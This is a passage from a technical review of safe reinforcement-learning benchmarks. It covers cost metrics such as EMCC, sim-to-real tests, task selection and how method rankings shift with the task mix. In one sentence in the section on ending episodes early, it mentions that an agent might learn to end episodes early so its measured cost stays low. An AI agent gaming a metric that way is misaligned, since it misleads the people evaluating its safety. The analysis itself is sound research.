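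### Domains that have simulators but no separate cost

Driving is the clearest example of a domain that safe-RL suites leave out even though good simulators exist. CARLA and MetaDrive both simulate traffic, which provides hazards that move independently of the agent, and both can supply camera images. But according to the HASARD paper, researchers who use CARLA have often subtracted penalties for collisions and excessive lane changes from the reward. Researchers have done the same for leaving the track in TORCS, a racing simulator. A constrained method can't run on such a task until someone separates the penalties from the reward and chooses a limit for them.

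The same is true of several industrial suites. PC-Gym simulates chemical processes with disturbances and operating limits. SustainGym covers tasks such as electric-vehicle charging and data-centre scheduling, and changes conditions between training and testing. OR-Gym has classic problems such as bin packing and supply-chain management. According to Ramanujam and colleagues' comparison, OR-Gym and SustainGym handle violations by ending the episode early or reducing the reward, and neither works directly with safe-RL algorithms.

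This kind of gap is relatively easy to close because the hard part, a realistic simulation, already exists. Somebody still has to decide which penalties concern safety and which concern performance, and SafeOR-Gym's two treatments of blackouts show that this is not always obvious.

### Learning from recorded data

Another gap is that in all the experiments above, the agent learns by trial and error, which is unacceptable on a real power grid and expensive with a real robot. Offline RL avoids this by learning from a fixed set of recordings. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (DSRL) provides such recordings for 38 tasks, from robot control to driving, together with baseline methods. The data was generated with existing safe-RL algorithms, and DSRL includes filters that researchers can use to modify it.

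An offline agent learns from recordings, so it causes no harm during training and the usual measure of unsafe behaviour during training no longer applies. The main risk is that the finished policy may take actions that the recordings hardly cover. DSRL lets researchers test for this, but it draws on popular existing tasks, so it adds a new way of learning but relatively few new tasks. Its recordings come from trained algorithms, whereas a warehouse's logs would come from human drivers and older machines and might contain hardly any collisions to learn from.

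### When a suite need not resemble the application

Some researchers think a safe-RL suite need not resemble the real world. The HASARD paper describes the suite as a foundation for developing methods that others can refine, not as a replica of the full complexity of real applications. Ray and colleagues took a similar view of Safety Gym. Simple tasks take less compute, so researchers can run more seeds, and they make it easier to work out why a method failed. On this view, a suite tests how a method handles constraints, and whoever builds the application will train and test a new policy anyway.

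I think this is right for some claims.

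## Under which conditions safety is measured

A suite can contain the right hazard but test it only under favourable conditions. If the warehouse operator reads that a robot kept its cost below 25 in a task full of danger zones, she still needs to know whether that figure was measured during or after training, whether the layout was new to the robot, whether its motors and sensors worked perfectly, and whether anyone has run it outside a simulator.

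### During training or after it

Violations during training harm nobody if all the training happens in a simulator. Ray and colleagues measured them anyway because they expected developers to move training into the real world for problems that simulators capture badly, such as working alongside people. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead compared methods on six control and driving tasks by how close the finished policy came to zero cost, and accepted violations during training. In their view, allowing no violations during training is closer to optimal control and relies on a known model of the system or a carefully designed safety function. Their learning curves still plot the cost of current episodes separately from the cost of the whole run, so readers can judge a method by either standard.

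An agent can meet a safety standard during training and still produce a final policy that fails one. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained CPO on the easier Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium. Its cost rate (total cost over training divided by total steps) was 0.01, or about 10 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The final policies averaged a cost of 42.6 per episode, well above the limit of 25. The worst half of the test episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall average, so the other half had no cost. Each run had only ten test episodes, so a few bad ones may explain the gap, but a low cost rate during training doesn't show that the final policy is safe.

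The cost rate can also hide bursts of violations. Suppose two training runs each have 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. In the first, the robot enters a danger zone 25 times per episode, for one step each time. In the second, it spends the first 25 episodes entirely inside a zone and then never enters one again. Both runs have 25,000 unsafe steps out of a million, so both have a cost rate of 0.025. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and the zone is a loading bay, the second robot blocks the bay for 100 seconds at a time. Training it for another 9,000 episodes without violations would cut its cost rate to 0.0025, although the harm already done would be the same.

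### Measuring the longest run of violations

To separate such cases, Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). An agent collects episodes in batches between updates. For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, let $m_\tau$ be the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ the episode's length. Then

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{MCC}_D\big].$$

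A value of 0.5 means that the longest run typically fills half an episode. Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of batches. In the example above, with one episode per batch, the robot that clips zones would score 0.001 throughout. The other robot would score about 0.75 in the first third and 0 after that, because it spends 25 of the worst 33 batches in the first third entirely inside a zone.

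The experiments covered five methods. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn only from fresh experience. The other three are variants of SAC, which also reuses old experience: SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-LB (which replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a barrier that penalises cost more steeply near the limit) and WCSAC (which limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes). The experiments used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and four levels of Circle2D, a small new environment. In Circle2D, the agent earns reward for getting close to the centre of a round forbidden region, and the best safe spot is at the end of a corridor on the far side. Episodes last 50 steps.

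These two comparisons, averaged over three training runs per method, show how far EMCC can depart from the usual measures:

| Task | Method | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Final cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 | 5 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 |
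| Point Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.73 | 25 |
| Point Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.4 | 25 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but in the middle of training, the longest violations in WCSAC's worst batches lasted about 28 of the 50 steps, compared with about 15 for CPO. The ranking was reversed for the finished policies, with WCSAC at almost no cost and CPO above the limit. Which method is better therefore depends on whether violations during training matter.

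On Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian was unsafe twice as often as TRPO-Lagrangian but in shorter runs. Eckel and colleagues count the shorter runs in its favour because they consider a long violation more harmful than a few brief ones, and because the agent learns where the boundary is from brief crossings. That reasoning suits hazards that get worse with exposure, such as an overheating motor or a blocked aisle, better than it suits collisions, where five brief contacts may injure five people. An agent that alternated between safe and unsafe steps would have an expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) value close to zero despite being unsafe half the time, so EMCC can supplement the cost rate but can't replace it.

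Batch size also affects the scores, because EMCC counts only the worst episode in each batch. The SAC-based methods collected one episode per batch, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10, or 20 on Point Circle. Suppose only one episode in 100 has a violation, and it lasts half the episode. With one episode per batch, the worst tenth of batches averages 0.05. With 20, about 18% of batches include a bad episode, so the worst tenth averages 0.5, ten times higher for the same behaviour. This may explain some of TRPO-Lagrangian's apparent disadvantage on Point Circle. The Circle2D result is more convincing, because CPO had the lower EMCC even though its larger batches tend to raise the score.

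Eckel and colleagues also report that EMCC generally fell during training for the two methods that use only fresh experience, which suggests that their most dangerous exploration comes early. But on the Goal task, for example, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC rose from 0.34 to 0.39 in the last third of training. The SAC-based methods had no clear trend, and on a speed-limit task SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC rose from 0.61 to 0.97. An operator who plans to let a robot keep learning after deployment therefore can't assume that its most dangerous exploration is over once its reward looks good.

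### Ending an episode early

Cost per episode is misleading when episodes can end early. The speed-limit task, which uses a one-legged hopping robot, was the only one of the seven tasks in which an episode could end before its time limit. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode on this task than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. Eckel and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to end episodes early, which would keep its cost down without making it safer.

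Because EMCC divides by episode length, it reversed the ranking for the first third of training, with 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB. The paper calls TRPO-Lagrangian's score substantially higher, but the gap is modest, and the difference in batch size could account for some of it. In the last third, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was far lower, at 0.24 against SAC-LB's 0.90.

Cost per step also shows the problem. The humanoid in the earlier example speeds until it falls on its twentieth step, so its total cost of 20 is within the episodic limit of 25. But its cost per step is 1, which is 40 times the average of 0.025 that the same limit allows over a full 1,000-step episode. Researchers can show this by reporting average episode length next to average cost. A suite's designer can also add a cost for the fall itself, as CRAX does in its Pathway task.

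### New layouts

Safety Gym rearranges its objects at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues did this because many earlier RL benchmarks required little or no generalisation, so an agent could succeed by memorising a route. Object positions vary continuously, so the number of possible layouts is practically endless. The suite doesn't divide them into training and test sets, although Ray and colleagues note that its tools make this easy.

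The missing division between training and test layouts matters little when both come from the same distribution. Nearly every test episode gives the agent a layout it has not seen before, so a low safety cost in testing is evidence that it can avoid familiar objects in unfamiliar places.

Safety Gym tests agents on new layouts, but the number, size and type of objects follow the same rules as in training. The results are therefore not evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar hazards. An agent that has only met zones and vases has never had to decide what to do about a ladder, and its lidar has no channel for one. An equivalent warehouse test would rearrange familiar shelves and pallets, but would not include a delivery of unusually long pipes.

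Existing tasks can provide a harder test if agents are trained on Level 1 and tested on Level 2, which has more hazards. This works for the Button tasks because both levels use the same types of hazard and penalise the same mistakes. It works badly for Goal and Push, where hitting a vase or a pillar is penalised only at Level 2, so an agent that fails there might be doing what it learned at Level 1. A fairer test would keep the penalty rules fixed and change only the number, size or speed of the objects. AI Safety Gridworlds does something similar when it moves the lava after training.

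### Changed physics, noise and disturbances

Safety Gym varies the layout, but the robot's mass, motors and sensors are the same in every episode. Real robots carry different loads, their wheels wear, and their sensors get dirty. Two other suites include such changes.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite listed earlier as Safe-Control-Gym. Its three simple systems are a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The other suite, Google's Real-World RL suite, adds difficulties to standard simulated control tasks. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) combines several of these difficulties in one benchmark. The table compares the options in these two suites with Safety Gym's standard tasks.

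| Change | Safety Gym | Safe-Control-Gym | Real-World RL suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical properties, such as mass or length | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noise in motor commands | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noise in sensor readings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside forces, such as wind | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Delayed readings, actions and rewards | No | Not listed | Yes |
| Stuck or dropped sensors | No | Not listed | Yes |

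Safe-Control-Gym can add noise continuously, as a sudden lasting shift, or as a single jolt. It also lets a second agent choose the outside forces, so a controller can train against an opponent. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these options may make it more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving policies from simulation to real robots.

Robustness to one change doesn't imply robustness to another, so a claim that a method is robust needs to specify the disturbance. Yuan and colleagues tested several controllers on the cart while varying the length of the pole or adding noise to the motor commands. PPO coped better with different pole lengths if it had trained on poles of random length. RAP, a method trained against an opponent that disturbed its commands, coped well with noisy commands but less well with a different pole length. Two controllers that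 start from an approximate model of the physics were less affected by pole length than the RL methods but had no advantage against noise.

In the Real-World RL suite, the performance of both tested learners dropped drastically even at the mildest setting of the combined difficulties, which neither was designed to handle. This drop was in task performance, which can fall without an increase in safety violations. For example, a robot with a dead sensor might stop moving, earning little reward but committing no violations. Researchers have to measure violations under the changed conditions to learn whether agents stay safe.

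*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on six simulated tasks, with dynamics that differ from those used in training. One baseline was trained in a single version of the simulator. Another used domain randomisation, the standard technique for preparing a policy for the real world, which trains it across many versions with different physical properties. The paper's own method, also called SPiDR, stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks after the change in dynamics, but neither baseline did.

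Domain randomisation can fail because it limits the average cost over all the simulated versions. If half of them give a cost of 5 and the other half 45, the average is 25 and the policy passes. If the real robot resembles the second half, its cost is 45. There is also the possibility that every version is wrong in the same way. As and colleagues prove a bound on the real cost that covers both problems:

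$$C_{\text{real}}\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

$C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average discounted cost in simulation, $D$ is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the actual one, and $L$ measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a small error at each step can greatly affect the total.

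Calculating $D$ requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it by predicting the next state with several simulated versions of the robot and measuring how much the predictions vary. During training, it adds a multiple of this variance to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ. On the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of versions, eight were enough to keep the cost within the limit.

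Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect guide, because simulators that all leave out the same effect will agree and still be wrong. The proof assumes that the added penalty is large enough to cover the true error. The race-car task offers some reassurance, since its training simulator left out effects present in the test version and only SPiDR met the limit. Training with a lower limit would give a cruder margin, but it would restrict the robot even in situations that the simulator models well.

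### From simulation to hardware

Ji and colleagues' warning about transfer to the real world has direct support from As and colleagues, who trained policies entirely in simulation and also measured constraint costs on two physical robots. They ran five trials on a fast remote-controlled car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1.

On both robots, the policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. SPiDR's policies met it in both settings. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with PPO in place of SAC and again found that domain randomisation was safe only in simulation. The samples are too small to reveal rare failures, but a few trials are enough to detect a large excess in average cost. For readers of benchmark results, the baseline's failure matters more than SPiDR's success, because it shows that a policy can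 meet the limit across many randomised versions of a simulation and still exceed it on a real robot.

The extra caution had little effect on performance. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target. RAMU, a robustness method run with its default settings, followed its commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest.

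Many hardware demonstrations are less informative about safety because they don't count violations. Mestres and colleagues trained their drone policy in simulation with random variation in thrust, drag and delays, and with some obstacles that flew towards the drone. They report violation rates for the simulator, while for the real drone they report that it avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. That is encouraging, but they give no real-world violation rate to compare with the simulated one.

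The most demanding test is to let an agent learn on the real robot and measure its cost in every episode. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres to reach a target. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so harder crashes counted more. The limit of 15 allowed minor contact. Their method, SBSRL, learns several models of how the car moves and requires each new policy to meet the cost limit in all of them. Over 75 episodes with each of three random seeds, it earned more reward than its starting policy and kept its average cost within the limit throughout. A version that applied the limit only to the average of the models' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

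Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 steps of real driving (about seven minutes at the car's 60 steps per second) with a safe but mediocre policy, and trained the models on that data. Some head start like this is unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing about a system can't know which actions are safe. Their theoretical guarantee also requires at least one policy that is safe under every plausible version of the car's behaviour. Ray and colleagues gave the agents no head start in their Safety Gym experiments, so the cost rates there include violations from before the robots had learned what a danger zone was. Those rates are therefore poor evidence of how safely a robot would learn if it started with a safe policy and improved on it.

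A simulator also resets itself after every episode, without human effort or risk. Vignola and colleagues list the need for resets as a limitation of their method, because on hardware somebody has to put the car back at the start each time. In a warehouse, that person would have to walk onto the floor with a robot that is still learning.

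## How tasks are chosen for suites and for papers

Suite designers and the researchers who use their suites both choose which tasks a method is tested on. Designers look for tasks in which reward and safety conflict, and they set the difficulty so that current methods neither succeed immediately nor fail completely. They also copy many tasks from earlier work. Researchers who test a new method then run only some of the tasks in a suite. All of these choices can be sensible, but each one limits what a warehouse operator, for example, can conclude when she reads that a method is safe.

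### Tasks in which reward and safety conflict

Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained PPO and TRPO on Safety Gym to show that its tasks are not "trivially" safe. Both algorithms earned high returns by taking unsafe actions, while the constrained methods earned lower returns and incurred lower costs. They report no task that failed this check. They may have removed some, or they may have designed every task around a conflict between reward and safety from the start. Either way, the suite leaves out tasks where the two agree.

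Unconstrained agents are also unsafe in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO exceeded the cost limit on all 26 single-agent tasks in the main comparison by Ji and colleagues. Its cost was 1.3 times the limit on a box-pushing task with the four-legged Doggo robot and 38 times on the humanoid running task.

However, an unsafe baseline doesn't prove that safety reduces reward, because an agent can also be unsafe through incompetence. On the Level 1 Push task with the simplest robot, PPO's cost was 2.3 times the limit. CPO earned 2.2 times as much reward as PPO with a cost at 80% of the limit, and CUP earned slightly more than CPO at the same cost. PPO had probably not learned to push the box properly. A stronger test for conflict between reward and safety would compare the best return that any method achieves with the best return within the limit.

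In the running tasks, the designers set the size of the conflict between reward and safety by putting the speed limit at half the robot's top speed. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO on these tasks and earned 45% less reward. If reward were proportional to speed, a runner that never broke the limit would lose at least half its reward. The 45% loss therefore reflects the designers' choice of limit more than the method.

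The operator can learn from tasks like these how a method behaves when safety and reward conflict, but not how many of her own jobs involve such a conflict. Suppose a robot drops its load and loses its reward whenever it hits something. An ordinary agent would learn to avoid collisions without any constraint, and a constrained method might only slow the robot down. The suites contain no tasks of this kind, so they can't show whether that would happen.

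### Tasks that current methods can partly solve

Tomilin and colleagues wanted CRAX to be hard enough to stay useful but not so hard that nobody could make progress, so they gave each task family three levels. They designed Level 1 so that most existing methods could learn a reasonable policy, and left substantial room for improvement at Level 3. In the Goal family, higher levels have smaller targets and more hazards. In Lift, each level requires the six-legged robot to keep one more leg off the ground.

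Ramanujam and colleagues limited the difficulty of SafeOR-Gym by making most of it deterministic, so the same decisions always have the same consequences. Real factories and power grids face breakdowns and uncertain demand, but the designers argue that existing methods already struggle without this uncertainty and that a controlled setting gives a clear baseline. They built one version of the maintenance task in which machines fail at random, and most algorithms performed much as they had in the deterministic version. The suite stores demand and similar quantities in separate data files, so other researchers could add more uncertainty without rewriting the tasks.

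Testing on deterministic tasks first makes sense for research, since random breakdowns would make a failure harder to diagnose. But it leaves a large gap for someone choosing a method to run a factory, because a good result on these tasks is not evidence that the method can cope with unexpected events.

Filtering by difficulty also changes what a success rate means. Suppose method A solves seven of ten tasks and method B solves five. A designer then removes four tasks that every method solves and one that none does. A solves three of the remaining five tasks and B solves one, so their success rates fall from 70% and 50% to 60% and 20%. The filter keeps the order of the methods and doubles the gap between them, which is useful for research. But the new rates don't estimate how often a method would succeed on tasks that weren't selected for difficulty.

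### Tasks copied from earlier work

Much of what the suites cover depends on what their designers could adapt. Ji and colleagues created the six single-agent Velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium by adding a speed limit to standard MuJoCo running robots, such as the ant and the half-cheetah, which RL researchers already used to study movement. A survey of how legged robots hurt people would probably have produced a different list of tasks.

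Four of CRAX's eight families (Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity) come from Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four (Pathway, Height, Lift and Reach) are new. CRAX leaves out Button, the only one of Safety Gym's three original tasks with moving hazards. For an operator mainly worried about people walking around, Button was the closest thing to a relevant test in the older suites.

Copying tasks is useful mainly because researchers can compare new results with old ones, but tasks with the same name may differ. Ji and colleagues changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots because the originals shook too much, so Point Goal results from 2019 and 2023 come from slightly different robots. Tomilin and colleagues compared training curves on the closest matching task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, which is a good way to check whether a copy behaves like the original.

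Copying also gives designers a chance to fix faults. Ji and colleagues found that Safety Gym's optional ray-traced lidar failed to detect objects low to the ground. Copying it unchanged would have accidentally made some hazards invisible.

Because three related suites use copies of the same Goal task, good results on all three show that a method still works when the software and robot details change, not that it works on three different problems.

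### How Circle became a benchmark task

Joshua Achiam, one of Safety Gym's creators, had used Circle tasks in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Safety Gym's software includes a similar task, but Ray and colleagues listed it as a debugging task, along with running in a straight line and moving upwards. None of the three is in their benchmark, and they don't explain why.

The designers of the first suite used Circle for debugging. Ji and colleagues made it a full benchmark task in Safety-Gymnasium and added walls designed for it. Circle accounts for 10 of Safety-Gymnasium's 40 navigation environments and is now also one of CRAX's eight families, so results on it are regularly used as evidence that methods are safe.

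If the robot is at position $(x,y)$ with velocity $(v_x,v_y)$, and the circle has radius $R$, the reward and cost in Safety-Gymnasium are

$$r=\frac{x\,v_y-y\,v_x}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\big|},\qquad c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } |x|>x_{\lim}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is a fraction whose numerator grows as the robot moves faster around the centre and whose denominator grows as it strays from the circle. The robot incurs a cost when it goes further than $x_{\lim}$ to either side. With a radius of 1.5 and $x_{\lim}=1$, about 54% of the circle is out of bounds, so the reward and the cost conflict. With $x_{\lim}=1.5$, the whole circle is within bounds and the conflict disappears. The designer can therefore choose almost any degree of conflict by moving the walls.

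Circle lacks the random layouts of the original benchmark tasks. Its boundary is always in the same place, so one good path works every time.

Constrained methods also keep more of their reward on Circle. PPO-Lagrangian earned on average 81% of PPO's reward on the five Level 1 Circle tasks, compared with 29% on the five Level 1 Goal tasks. It exceeded the cost limit on two of the Circle tasks and one of the Goal tasks. Someone who saw only the Circle results would conclude that safety requires giving up fairly little reward.

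Circle is still a good test of whether an agent can stay within a fixed boundary when crossing it would earn more reward, which some real robots need to do. But a good score on Circle is weak evidence that an agent can avoid obstacles in unfamiliar places, and an average over a whole suite hides the difference between these two abilities.

### Safety Gym's recommended six tasks

Ray and colleagues recommend a slate called SG6 for researchers with little computing power. In it, the Point robot is tested on Goal at Levels 1 and 2, Button at Level 1 and Push at Level 1, while the Car and Doggo robots are tested only on Goal at Level 1.

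Four of the slate's six tasks are Goal tasks, compared with a third of the full suite, and only one is at Level 2, compared with half of the full suite. The slate therefore gives more weight to driving to a target and to layouts with fewer hazards, which can change how methods compare.

Training one method with one seed takes 720 million steps on the full suite and 150 million on SG6, about a fifth as many. These totals assume 10 million steps for each Point or Car task and 100 million for each Doggo task.

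Doggo accounts for 600 million of the 720 million steps. A researcher could run all 12 Point and Car tasks in 120 million steps, fewer than SG6 requires. This would cover every job at both levels but leave out legged robots. It would be the better choice for a warehouse operator with wheeled robots, so researchers with a fixed computing budget still have to decide what to cover.

### What individual papers report

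The table shows the tasks in three papers on training methods or safety measures. The sample is small and non-random, so it can show that researchers choose different tasks but not how common each choice is. One of the papers, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025), introduces IP3O, a method that rewards an agent for staying below the cost limit and gradually turns that reward into a penalty as the agent exceeds it.

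| Paper | Tasks | Level of navigation tasks | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Car Circle; Goal and Push with Point and Car; speed limits with hopper and swimmer | 2 | 0 |
| Hazra and colleagues | Goal and Button; speed limits with ant, half-cheetah, humanoid and swimmer; Bullet-Safety-Gym; MetaDrive | 1 in a Goal test with different limits | 25, except in MetaDrive |
| Eckel and colleagues | Goal; Point Circle; speed limit with hopper; Circle2D | 1 for Goal | 25 on Goal and Point Circle; 5 on level 3 of Circle2D |

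All three papers draw on Safety-Gymnasium, but their results are hard to combine. Only the swimmer task clearly appears in the main comparisons of both Wagner and colleagues and Hazra and colleagues, and the cost limit is 0 in one comparison and 25 in the other. Other researchers choose much longer lists of tasks. For example, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared their method with earlier ones on 22 tasks.

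Wagner and colleagues say they chose Level 2 because it has the most hazards and is therefore the most challenging. They don't explain why they left out Button. Their set-up also describes two robots and three navigation tasks, which could make six combinations, but the main results cover only five, omitting Point Circle. There may be a simple reason for this, such as a lack of space, but they don't give one.

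Hazra and colleagues say that their three environments are widely used and provide diverse challenges. However, two of them, the speed-limit tasks and Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, belong to the same suite, and the paper describes the third, Bullet-Safety-Gym, as having similar situations. The selection is therefore less diverse than it appears from the number of environments.

Settings can vary between tasks too. IP3O has a parameter, $\alpha$, that controls how strongly it encourages the agent to stay below the limit. Hazra and colleagues set it to 0.5 for running, 0.1 for Goal and Button, and 1.0 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. At 0.1, the agent earned more reward but frequently broke the limit. The results describe three versions of the method, and a reader applying it to a new task doesn't know which version's results to expect. By contrast, Wagner and colleagues used one value of their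 method's main safety setting throughout.

Researchers also choose what to measure. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) presents a method meant to return the agent to safety quickly after it breaks the limit. The paper also proposes three measures: how long recovery takes, how much reward the agent keeps during recovery, and how often it breaks the limit in training. Measuring what a method is designed to improve is reasonable, but when the same people supply the method and the measures, readers should also look for the usual return and cost.

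The abstracts of these papers give little detail about which tasks were tested. Belouadah and colleagues refer to "navigation and locomotion benchmarks", Wagner and colleagues to a suite of Safety Gymnasium tasks, and Hazra and colleagues to benchmark environments. Someone reading only the abstract could easily assume the tests covered a whole suite.

### Selective choice and intent to flatter

A short task list can make a method look better than it is, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any task. A researcher who compares them on 20 tasks has a 94% chance of seeing the new method win at least seven. She can then report only seven of the tasks it won, giving it a perfect record. If she had chosen the seven tasks in advance, the chance of that result would have been 1 in 128.

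A researcher can end up with a set of tasks that favors her method without being dishonest. During development, she might drop tasks on which the method "isn't working yet" and never return to them.

There are also innocent reasons for a short list that have nothing to do with results:

- Computing power is limited. Tomilin and colleagues point out that researchers retrain agents many times to tune settings, repeat runs and test each part of an algorithm, so every extra task multiplies the work.
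- Readers want to compare a new method with old ones, which favours the tasks that earlier papers used.
- Software can be hard to run. Safety Gym's unmaintained physics library, for example, needs particular versions of a compiler.
- A task may not suit the question. Wagner and colleagues study strict safety, so it makes sense for them to choose the levels with the most hazards.

Readers can sometimes check the reason a paper gives for an omission. Wagner and colleagues write that they left the CRPO algorithm out of their comparison because its code is not publicly available. The open-source library OmniSafe does include a version, which Ramanujam and colleagues ran on SafeOR-Gym, but Wagner and colleagues may have meant the original authors' code.

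Two papers give some evidence that their tasks were not chosen to make their methods look good. Hazra and colleagues report that their method, IP3O, broke the limit slightly more than the best competing method on the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, which they could have left out. Wagner and colleagues chose tasks on which their own method falls well short of its goal of zero violations.

Researchers would provide better evidence by preregistering their tasks, which means publishing a dated list before they run the final experiments. They should also disclose which tasks they used to develop the method, because a list of tasks on which they had already tuned it would prove little. Preregistration is less reliable for simulated experiments because anyone can run them privately before writing the list.

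A rerun on the full suite is harder to manipulate. Other researchers would train the method on every task, using the published code with its settings unchanged. If the tasks were chosen independently of the results, the method's average advantage should be about the same on the omitted tasks as on the reported ones. A much smaller advantage on the omitted tasks would show that the original list favoured the method.

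Even if a method did well on the tasks a paper reports and poorly on those it omits, that wouldn't establish that the researchers selected the tasks to favor the method. Choosing tasks for comparability could produce the same pattern if researchers had spent years designing methods around those tasks. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the original training logs, which might show that the researchers had run the omitted tasks, seen poor results and left them out.

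Faster simulators make full reruns more practical. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated PPO and seven safe RL methods on all eight CRAX families at all three levels. Ten seeds per combination made 1,920 training runs of 500 million steps each. They used only one robot per family, although the Velocity tasks work with seven.

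## How the mix of tasks changes which method looks safe

Ji and colleagues published a reward and a cost for every method on every task they ran, so anyone can rescore the methods on a different mix of tasks. The results date from 2023 and are a poor guide to which method is best today, but they are detailed enough to show how much a ranking depends on the mix.

### Counting safe tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

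Ji and colleagues compared single-agent methods on 26 tasks. Twenty are Level 1 navigation tasks, which combine five robots with four jobs, and six are running tasks with a speed limit. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit of 25. CPPO-PID is their name for the PID-controlled penalty.

| Method | Goal (5) | Button (5) | Push (5) | Circle (5) | All navigation (20) | Running (6) | Total (26) |
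|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| CUP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| CPPO-PID | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| CPO | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

A researcher who used only the running tasks would rank CPO above PPO-Lagrangian, by six to five. On the navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian leads by 14 to eight.

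The evidence for this reversal is much stronger on the navigation tasks than on the running tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's only running failure was with the swimming robot, where its average cost was 27.68, and a slightly luckier test would have tied it with CPO. On navigation, allowing costs up to 10% above the limit would give CPO two more tasks and PPO-Lagrangian none, which still leaves a gap of four. The safest reading is that the navigation tasks separate these methods and the running tasks barely do. Adding running tasks to a comparison raises nearly every method's score and makes the differences look smaller.

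Ji and colleagues write that all the safe methods kept their average cost within the limit on the running tasks, but their table has four exceptions. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the limit with the swimmer (by 11% and 30%), and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it slightly with the half-cheetah and by 138% with the humanoid. The statement does hold if it refers to an average over all six tasks, since even TRPO-Lagrangian's average is 0.98 of the limit, but someone using the humanoid needs the cost to stay within the limit on that robot.

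Which method looks safe also depends on the robot. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on all four navigation tasks with Doggo, the four-legged robot, but on only one of four with Point, the simplest robot in the suite. CUP was safe on three of the four with Point. The rewards explain why PPO-Lagrangian was safest with Doggo, the hardest robot to control.

### Safe results from robots that do almost nothing

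With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of unconstrained PPO's reward on the Goal task, 1% on Button and 9% on Push. Its cost on Goal was 0.00 because a robot that travels very little rarely enters a danger zone. Circle, where it earned 77% of PPO's reward, was the only task that showed it could control Doggo while staying within the cost limit.

The harder version of Doggo's Goal task is an extreme case. All eight constrained methods were safe on it, but none earned even 1% of PPO's reward. If we only counted safe tasks, this one would be a success for all eight.

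*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a comparison of methods on different tasks, where an agent must reach a target and avoid danger on the way. Some baselines, including Sauté, often kept their cost low by staying in safe but useless places instead of completing the task.

An easy remedy is to count a result as safe only if the agent also earned some minimum reward. The next table shows the results of two such rules on the 20 navigation tasks.

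| Method | Safe | Safe, with at least 10% of PPO's reward | Safe, with at least 50% of PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| CUP | 11 | 8 | 3 |
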